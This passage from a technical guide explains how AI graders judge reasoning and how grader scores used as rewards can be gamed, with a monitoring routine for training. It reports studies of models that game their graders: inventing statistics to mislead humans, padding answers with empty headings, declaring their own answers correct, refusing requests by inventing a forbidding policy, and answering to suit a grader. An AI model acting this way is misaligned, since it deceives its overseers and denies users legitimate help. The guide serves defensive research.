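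Caps and deductions can also penalise the same fault twice. In the example about the price, the unjustified answer loses 5 points for its false premise under the second criterion and another under the deduction. The cap makes this harmless in that example, but in a longer rubric, deductions should apply only to false premises that no other criterion covers.

### Rubrics written by a model

Writing a rubric for every question takes expert time, so developers often have a language model do it. The resulting rubric may itself reward unjustified reasoning, the fault they want to remove. Two experts reviewed early versions of the grading schemes that Ma and colleagues generated and found that many gave partial credit for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. The experts considered this the most important problem to fix. Even a grader that applied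 those schemes perfectly would have given such answers undeserved credit.

The schemes also tended to follow the official solution. For one contest problem, the human-written scheme based partial credit on the strength of the bound the solver had proved, whereas the models' schemes based it on steps in the official argument. A solver who proved a useful but weaker bound in another way could have earned less than the work deserved. Ma and colleagues revised their instructions after such comments, and experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

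Review doesn't catch everything. For example, one QEDBench problem is to prove a statement about the orderings of the numbers 1 to n that is false as stated. A descent is a place where the next number is smaller. According to the problem, the number of orderings with no descents, minus the number with one, plus the number with two, and so on, equals the number of alternating orderings, which go up and down by turns. But for n = 2, the orderings are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the result is 1 − 1 = 0, although at least one of them counts as alternating.

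The expert rubric accounts for the difficulty by requiring separate treatment of even n, which helps a grader that might otherwise accept a fluent proof of a false claim. But it lists a failure to handle even n under both 0.75 and 0.5, so a grader could defend either score. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubric and human experts refined it, but the overlap remained. Rubric writers could find such problems by having two people score a few answers, following the rubric literally, and then rewrite any criterion on which the two differ.

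### Questions without a reference solution

Many questions in ethics, law or strategy have no single correct answer. A model argument for one side may still help, but a grader that treats it as the only acceptable answer will mark down good arguments for the other side. For legal exams, Nagl proposes a rubric that gives credit for arguments instead of results, has separate paths for different defensible decisions, and assesses later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision.

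A rubric writer can often specify what an argument has to show without settling the wider question. In the example about Aunt Dahlia, two critiques tried to identify which premise contains the "ought". Both would earn credit under the criterion "gives a reason why a premise is not purely descriptive". A better criterion is "shows that anyone who accepts the premise is committed to a claim about what someone ought to do", which only the critique of Premise 2 can meet.

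A model can write its own rubric for any question, as in the study by Feng and colleagues, but this is risky without a reference to check the rubric against. A model that takes the word "ought" in Premise 1 as proof of a moral claim may put that mistake into the rubric and then apply it to every critique.

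## Having the reasons checked, challenged or compared

A grader with a good rubric can still miss a flaw if it reads the rationale once and scores its general impression. Developers can have it check every step, or they can show it a critic's objections before it gives a score. They can also pool the verdicts of several graders or train one on experts' ratings. These methods add anywhere from one model call to thousands.

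### Checking one step at a time

Step checking replaces the general impression with a series of small questions:

1. Split the rationale into separate claims, and add any premise that it relies on but doesn't state.
2. Check whether each premise is true.
3. Check whether each inference follows from the claims before it.
4. Mark the claims that the conclusion needs.
5. Cap the score at the level of the weakest of those claims.

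Suppose someone argues that a lorry may cross a bridge because it weighs 18 tonnes empty and the limit is 20 tonnes, and because lorries of the same make cross every week. The delivery note, however, shows a load of 6 tonnes.

| Claim | Role | Result of the check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry weighs 18 tonnes empty | Stated premise, needed | True | 1 |
| The limit is 20 tonnes | Stated premise, needed | True | 1 |
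| The load weighs 2 tonnes or less | Unstated premise, needed | False | 0 |
| So the loaded lorry is within the limit | Inference, needed | Follows from the three premises | 1 |
| Lorries of the same make cross every week | Side remark, not needed | True | 1 |

The average is 0.8, although the loaded lorry is 4 tonnes over the limit. The cap lowers the score to 0. The cap would not apply if the side remark were the only false claim, because the argument doesn't depend on that remark.

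An argument is at most as likely to be right at every step as it is at its weakest step. If it needs ten steps and each is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A long chain of slightly doubtful steps therefore deserves less confidence than its weakest step does.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a version of step checking on proofs. Their grader first reads the whole proof, then examines each half closely, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it reports an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 readings, and the grader rejects obvious failures after the first reading.

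On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of the flawed proofs in a single reading and 82% with this procedure. The share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

Much of the benefit comes from the rule that one objection is enough to reject. Suppose a single reading catches a certain flaw 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of seven independent readings catches it is 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97%. A majority vote of the seven would catch it only 29% of the time, less often than a single reading. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference, whereas rejecting on any objection helped steadily as they added readings.

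False alarms add up in the same way. A grader that wrongly objects to a sound proof in 2% of readings would reject 13% of sound proofs after seven readings. At a 10% rate, it would reject 52%. In practice, readings by the same model tend to share mistakes, so both effects are smaller.

The procedure therefore suits only graders whose objections are usually right. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that the dataset labeled correct. In 10 of them, the model had found a critical error that the human annotators had missed, and only 4 of its objections were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 were baseless. The team may have been generous because it was reviewing its own method, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap between the two models.

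### Making unstated premises explicit

The false premise about the lorry's load was not in the text, so a grader that checked only the stated premises would have missed it. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that finds such premises automatically:

1. A language model looks for fallacies, then rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.
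2. It translates the list into formal logic.
3. A solver, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, determines whether the premises imply the conclusion and removes any that no proof uses.
4. The model translates the result back into English, and an LLM grader compares it with the original text.
5. If the logic or the comparison fails, the model tries again with feedback.

The team ran this on 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers, language models and other sources. The average reconstruction had about eight premises, and about 41% of them were unstated.

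All the reconstructions that the team tested for validity passed, compared with 81% for the best model using only a prompt. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the system revises each reconstruction until it passes the solver's check. The system can also make almost any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true".

That extra premise can mislead a grader of reasons. For example, an irrelevant rationale might be that 91 is not prime because reversing its digits gives 19, which is prime. The added premise is "if 91 reversed is a prime, then 91 is not prime". In standard formal logic, an "if" statement with a true second half counts as true, so this premise is true and the bad argument passes every check. The same happens with any rationale for a true conclusion. The grader has to test the general rule behind the added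 premise instead. Here the rule is that a number is not prime if its reversal is prime, and 13 refutes it, since 13 and 31 are both prime.

A grader should also record which premises the author stated and which the system supplied. Otherwise, the reconstruction just fills gaps in the author's reasoning.

Finally, a language model still decides whether the reconstruction matches the text, so the whole procedure is less certain than the solver. When Ryu and colleagues had people check their evaluation model, it was 99.0% accurate at translating into logic but only 89.5% accurate at choosing which of two reconstructions was closer to the original.

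### What formal proof checking can settle

In mathematics, people or models can go further and write the whole solution in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, so fluent prose can't make up for a missing justification.

This settles the matter when everyone agrees on the formal statement and the author wrote the formal proof. Otherwise, the formal statement may not mean the same thing as the original problem. For example, if a translator mistakenly wrote the converse of the earlier claim that a whole number with an even square is even, Lean would accept a proof of the converse, but the original claim would still have no proof. Lean's conventions can cause the same problem. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may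 not mean what a mathematician would expect.

Formal checking is also a poor test of a proof written in ordinary language. A model translating the proof may repair a gap in it, and Lean would then accept the repaired version rather than the author's. If the translation fails, the cause may be the translator's error rather than a flaw in the proof.

Formal methods also take a lot of computation. According to Huang and colleagues, one formal system needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to solve an average Putnam problem. Outside mathematics, a formal checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether a premise is true, such as the claim that drivers slow down for speed cameras.

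### Asking a critic before giving a score

A critic whose only task is to look for flaws may find some that a grader overlooks, but it may also invent some. To guard against invented flaws, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) use two levels of grading in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The first grader reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the problems it finds, and then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The second reads the list and judges whether the problems are real and justify the score.

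The team began by training the first grader on proofs that experts had scored. If the expert's score was s and the grader's was s′, the grader's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|.

This rewards a correct score even if the reasons for it are wrong. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because of a gap in the last step. A grader that also gave it 0.5, but criticized an imaginary error in the first step, would get the full reward of 1. A grader trained this way could give criticism that looks plausible but is unjustified.

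Experts therefore also scored the lists of problems, and the team trained the second grader on those scores. The team then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score for the list. If the second grader gave the imaginary error a score of 0, the reward fell from 1 to 0.

The average quality of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second grader gave these quality ratings, and training had rewarded the first grader for raising them, so experts might see a smaller improvement.

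The second grader can reject a false objection but can't add a real one that the first grader missed. To reduce misses, Shao and colleagues ran the first grader many times on each proof and had several runs of the second grader vote on every list that contained a problem. If enough of the lists behind a proof's lowest score passed the vote, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine problem, it received full marks. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

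For the hardest contest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs and judged them complete for 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam. The complete proofs had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model had usually identified the real flaws in its own work.

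This is good evidence that a proof is likely to be sound if many attempts to find flaws produce no confirmed objections. But it covers only 24 problems, including six from a Chinese contest, and it doesn't give the share of bad proofs that would pass. The first round alone takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 analyses per problem, which would be too expensive for most developers to use in routine grading.

One critique may be enough for easier material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming problems or grid puzzles and defend its answers. The same model then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model decided whether each answer was right. They compared the weaker model's accuracy with and without the critic, using a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

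The critic improved the grader's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairings, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, and the grader reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the grader checked the critic's claims for itself. One of the unsuccessful graders, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It apparently took the critique on trust and summarised it. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one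 would be enough.

A developer can test for both beforehand. For the first, they can have the critic and the grader judge the same labelled items separately. For the second, they can plant some false objections and see whether the grader accepts them.

This experiment scored answers, and a critic can judge answers very well without examining the reasons. Such a critic would approve all the matched versions, because their conclusions are all correct. A critic grading rationales should be instructed to take the conclusion as true and look for flaws in the support.

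### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a grader decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than the grader. The method relies on lying convincingly being harder than refuting a lie. The opponent can point to a false premise, so the grader has to settle only that point.

The experiments have given mixed results. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the grader couldn't see. The gains shrank when the grader could see the whole text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the quotations. Graders of written rationales usually have the whole text, so the less favourable results are the relevant ones.

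Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known developments in science and technology. People chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate about them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for either the true or the false claim, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

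The debate group's accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The group's percentages imply that it had 92 people, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes 50%. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about 9 percentage points, with an interval from about −6 to 24. Debate probably corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the study doesn't show that it made people reliable.

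Results for models in the grader's role varied even more. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A grader that can't identify the better argument may lose confidence in a correct view. People's ratings similarly moved towards the middle when Palta and colleagues showed them opposing arguments together.

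Even a capable opponent can fail if the argument is too large to refute. Suppose a debater claims that an enormous number is prime and splits the proof into a thousand claims, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, so the opponent may know that one of the claims is false but be unable to find it in a practical amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Its proposed solution lets the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one, but so far the case for this is theoretical.

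The same problem can arise without a debate when a rationale has hundreds of steps. A grader's failure to find an error is then weak evidence that there is none. A simple precaution is to limit the rationale's length or require the author to give a short argument for each major step, and to give no credit for anything the grader can't check.

### Panels of graders

Several graders can also score the same rationale separately and combine their scores. This removes some random errors, but not mistakes that all of them make. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues concluded that such panels usually improve grading, while debates among graders often make it worse.

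In these debates, several copies of one model took roles such as critic and scientist and discussed which of two answers was better. This differs from a debate between advocates in front of an independent grader, so the result isn't direct evidence against that design.

The team measured how often a verdict failed to reverse when the two answers swapped places. A panel of three strong models had a slightly lower rate than its best member, at 6.7% compared with 7.2% on easy comparisons and 24.5% compared with 25.0% on hard ones. Discussion raised the rate for the small model Qwen3-4B from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy comparisons and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. For the larger Qwen3-30B, discussion raised the rate on easy comparisons but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones.

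Carro and colleagues measured correctness instead of consistency and found a similar pattern. When people voted independently, the accuracy of their group decisions rose from 43.1% before reading a debate to 62.5% after. Discussion after the debate didn't improve their accuracy further. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, so the discussion mostly spread the view that was already more common.

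Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models from different developers, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Going from three graders to seven made no significant difference under any procedure. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore choose three different models over seven copies of one, and collect each model's scores before showing it the others'.

### Training a grader on expert ratings

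All the designs so far rely on a model that can already recognise a bad reason on close inspection. If it can't, experts can use their ratings to show it which reasons are bad. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tried this with Qwen 3.6-27B, the model that had given high scores to worthless philosophical critiques.

The model reads a position and a critique and answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each before answering. Training adjusts these probabilities to resemble a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the expert's rating corresponds to a 3, the penalty is small for a 2 or a 4 and large for a 9. This allows for some uncertainty in the expert's rating and stops the model from reaching a middling average by splitting its probability evenly between the two ends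 of the scale.

The team split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. In all five, the trained model ranked the test critiques better than the untrained one and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training might close more. On one split, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. A separate run with twelve passes reached 0.053, although it used 262 critiques instead of 343.

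The largest improvement was on bad critiques. On one test set, the share of worthless model-written critiques that scored 0.9 or above fell from 29% to 0%, and the share of human-written ones fell from 10% to 0%. There were only 58 model-written critiques, so the true share could still be as high as about 5%. A model that gave nothing a high score would also reach 0%. The better rankings show that the model learned more than that, but anyone who repeats the exercise should also report how many good critiques still score 0.9 or above.

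The trained grader has other limits. It mostly learned Emery Cooper's judgement. It gives a number without reasons, so a developer can't see which flaw, if any, it detected. And because weak critiques in the dataset tend to come from language models, it may have partly learned to score critiques lower for arguing the way such models do. Testing it on strong critiques by language models and weak ones by people would show whether it has.

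Training on human preferences can also teach a grader the raters' biases. Feng and colleagues tested six specially trained graders on hard comparisons. Five were more consistent than the models they were trained from, and one was less consistent, which the team attributes to biases in the training data.

This design mainly requires expert time. At 5 to 15 minutes for each short critique, one expert needs about 29 to 86 hours for 343 ratings. After that, each new rating needs only one short answer from a medium-sized model, so this is one of the cheapest designs for large volumes.

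### Which design to try first

The best method depends on the material, the experts available and the budget for each score. A developer should first test any method on matched versions, because many of these results measure whether a grader picks the right answer, not whether it rewards unjustified reasons. The table lists suggested starting points.

| Material | Expert help | Budget per item | Design to try first |
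|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics that the author can write in formal language | Someone to confirm the formal statement | High | Formal proof checking |
| Written proofs | A few experts to audit a sample | Medium | Step checking with a strong model that rejects on any confirmed error |
| Written proofs with high stakes | Experts to settle doubtful cases | High | Repeated search for flaws, with a second grader to confirm each one |
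| Code and logic puzzles | None beyond a labelled test set | Low | One critique, if the critic is better than the grader and the grader checks its claims |
| Ethics, strategy or law, in large volumes | Enough for several hundred ratings | Low | A grader trained on the ratings, with a separate test set |
| Ethics, strategy or law, in small volumes | One or two experts for occasional cases | Medium | Reconstruction of the argument, then separate scores from three different models, with disagreements sent to an expert |
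| Contested questions with human graders | Several people per item | High | A short debate followed by independent votes |

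## What happens when the score selects or trains a model

A developer can use a grader's scores to pick the best of several rationales, or to train a model to write more rationales like the high-scoring ones. Both uses favour whatever the grader overrates. Because training changes the rationales being graded, a grader that is accurate enough to measure a model can still fail when its scores are used as a reward.

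### Why an adequate measure can be a bad reward

Suppose an invented grader passes 95% of justified rationales and 30% of unjustified ones. If 30% of a model's rationales are justified, the justified share of those that pass is

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.285 / 0.495 = 0.58.

Selection helps in this case, since it raises the justified share from 30% to 58%. Now suppose training shifts the mix until only 10% of the model's rationales are justified. The justified share of those that pass is then

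0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.095 / 0.365 = 0.26.

The grader has not changed, but a rationale it passes after training is less likely to be justified than a rationale picked at random before training.

Training could shift the mix this way even though the grader passes justified rationales about three times as often, because the 30% pass rate for unjustified rationales is an average over many kinds. If the pass rates were fixed, the shift would lower the overall pass rate from 49.5% to 36.5%, so training wouldn't favor it. But a model can raise its pass rate by giving more of the unjustified rationales that the grader accepts. For example, the grader might pass every unjustified rationale that cites a theorem by name and none of the others. A model that gave only rationales of this kind would pass every time, compared with 95% of the time for a model that always justified its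 answers. If 10% of a model's rationales were justified and the rest cited an irrelevant theorem, 99.5% would pass, and fewer than one in ten of those would be justified.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the above-average ones more likely. A trick that appears by chance can become common if it reliably raises the score. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model raises its score without doing the task better.

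### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict people's judgements, then uses its predictions as the reward for another model. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed two simple tests of the kind people tend to run.

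The team hired 35 readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The table shows how their errors changed after the model was trained. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and source of the reward | All errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
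|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, though the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, the readers did worse than chance. The trained model backed wrong answers with convincing invented statistics. It also argued more consistently than the untrained model, which sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

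The models were small and are now out of date, and later work disputes the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training procedure had cut the stories short. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since people with little time can't check everything either.

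Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but their control suggests it was not the only cause. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about graders that can't check an argument against its source than about human feedback in general.

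### Training on rubric scores

In more recent experiments, the reward comes from an LLM that grades answers with a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were never used as the reward.

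Every 25 training steps, the team counted the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit but which all three panel members rejected.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
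| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Agreement of 83% might be enough to compare models roughly. But new credits show what the model is learning, and by the end of the medical run, most of them were undeserved by the panel's standard. About a sixth of all undeserved credits went to answers that made the required claim but left out a supporting element the rubric asked for, such as a rationale.

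A stronger grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a 7-point scale, their ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.10 for relevance.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the weight in such rubrics rewards an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depends on checking for errors or unwanted content. After training, the model's answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This is consistent with the rubrics encouraging padding, though the team did not test that explanation by training with different rubrics. A rubric for reasoning would have the same weakness if it gave points for each reason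 and deducted none for bad ones.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model using GPT-4o-mini's scores as the reward and tracked its progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent grader. On medical questions, Sonnet's score for the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but had little content.

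Their remedy is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the score. With about half the criteria left out, Sonnet's average score over the last 200 steps was 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medicine. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak, so the remedy slowed the hacking but didn't stop it.

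Both studies graded whole answers rather than reasons alone, and both used other models to check quality. Those models may share the grader's faults.

### When training misleads the second grader too

Graders sometimes reward plausible but unjustified reasons. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to imitate the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They then used the small graders' scores to train other models and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

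| Small grader | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Outcome by gpt-oss-120b's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores without reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, scores without reasoning but with a rubric | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons first, trained only on scores | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons first, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |

Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict which grader would work as a reward. The only grader that worked had lower agreement than two of those that failed.

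Even that success was false. The team read 100 outputs from a model trained against the last grader and found that it had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal correct. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this did not help. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public benchmark. A developer who compared only the two graders' scores would have seen both rise.

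The model gave an empty reason when it praised its own refusal, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a milder version. Trained models gained rubric credit by claiming that their answers were correct or met the criteria. Their scores fell when a grader had to quote supporting text and ignore such claims. In one run, after 600 training steps, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric scores could no longer be used to rank those answers.

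### Learning the task or learning the grader

Where the grader is right, a model that has learned to justify its answers will write rationales similar to those of a model that has learned what its grader accepts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which a model can do without representing a grader, for example by citing irrelevant theorems out of habit. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

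Their test changes what a model believes about the grader. They train two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain way of writing code and the developer prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure, called the grader gap, is

(how often the first copy uses that way of writing) − (how often the second copy does).

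If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. To check the method, they compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to reward hack. The grader gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the trained version.

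*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes an example in which a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number and also shown a stray piece of text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. It answered 4. The paper describes its sample transcripts as cherry-picked, so the example doesn't show how common this behavior is. The tests covered coding style and honesty, not the quality of reasons.

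If the result carries over to reasoning, a model might give good reasons only where it expects a grader to look for them. A developer can test for a simpler version of the problem by using questions where the grader is known to overrate a particular bad reason. If the model gives that reason more often after training, it has learned the grader's mistake, whether the cause is habit or reward-seeking.

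### Training that improved checked reasoning

Training against a grader doesn't always go wrong. The best example is DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers kept updating its two-level grader as the model's proofs improved. Experts judged its proofs complete for most of the contest problems, but those proofs also came from a long search, so it's unclear how much the training contributed.

Other cases show better answers but not necessarily better reasons. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical model on HealthBench, a separate set of questions with rubrics written by doctors. When they trained it with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, its score kept rising until training ended, but with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, it lost a quarter of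 its gain after step 200.

In each case, the reward came from a source that could detect most of the relevant failures. Such a source is harder to arrange for philosophical or strategic arguments.

### A routine for monitoring training

Anyone who trains a model on a grader's scores needs evidence that doesn't come from that grader. The experiments suggest four regular checks:

1. Keep a held-out set of matched versions, and measure J − P (the grader's mean score for justified reasons minus its mean score for plausible but unjustified ones) before training and after every update to the grader.
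2. Add new pairs as training proceeds by having an expert repair the current model's unjustified rationales, and measure J − P on these pairs separately.
3. Have a second grader from another developer score a sample of rationales every 20 to 25 training steps, and never use its scores as a reward.
4. Have experts rate a random sample of the rationales that the reward grader passed, without knowing which stage of training they came from.

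The new pairs matter because an unchanged grader will give roughly the same scores to the same texts, so its J − P on the original set can't show whether the model has started producing a new kind of bad reason.

The second grader can be expensive, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini for the same amount of text, but it needs to grade only a sample. How the gap between the two graders' scores changes is more informative than how large it is because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias in either grader can't make one score rise while the other falls.

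The expert sample can be fairly small. In the invented example, the share of passed rationales that were justified fell from 58% to 26%. If experts reviewed 50 passed rationales at each check, the 95% intervals would be about 44% to 72% and 14% to 38%. These don't overlap, so the experts would notice the fall. They would need a larger sample to detect a smaller decline. Reviewing 50 short rationales at 5 to 15 minutes each takes about 4 to 12.5 hours.

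The following signs call for a stop until someone has read the rationales:

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| The reward rises while expert ratings stay flat or fall | The model is learning what the grader overrates |
| The second grader's score falls while the reward rises | The same, at a lower cost to detect |
| Rationales keep getting longer without better expert ratings | The grader or rubric rewards padding |
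| J − P shrinks on new pairs | The model has found bad reasons that the grader can't tell from good ones |
| Rationales describe themselves as correct or complete | The model is writing for the grader |
| Nearly every answer to a question gets full marks | The score no longer separates good reasons from bad ones |

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the measure uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

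A developer can test the routine before relying on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the reward, which makes it possible to locate the step at which hacking begins. For example, a short run with a planted bonus for the word "clearly" would show whether the checks catch the problem and how soon.

After stopping training, the developer should return to the last saved version that the experts rated well, since the latest version may be worse. The developer can then add the bad rationales that the grader failed to catch to its training data or to the rubric's list of reasons that earn no points. Before training resumes, the revised grader should pass a test on pairs not used to revise it.
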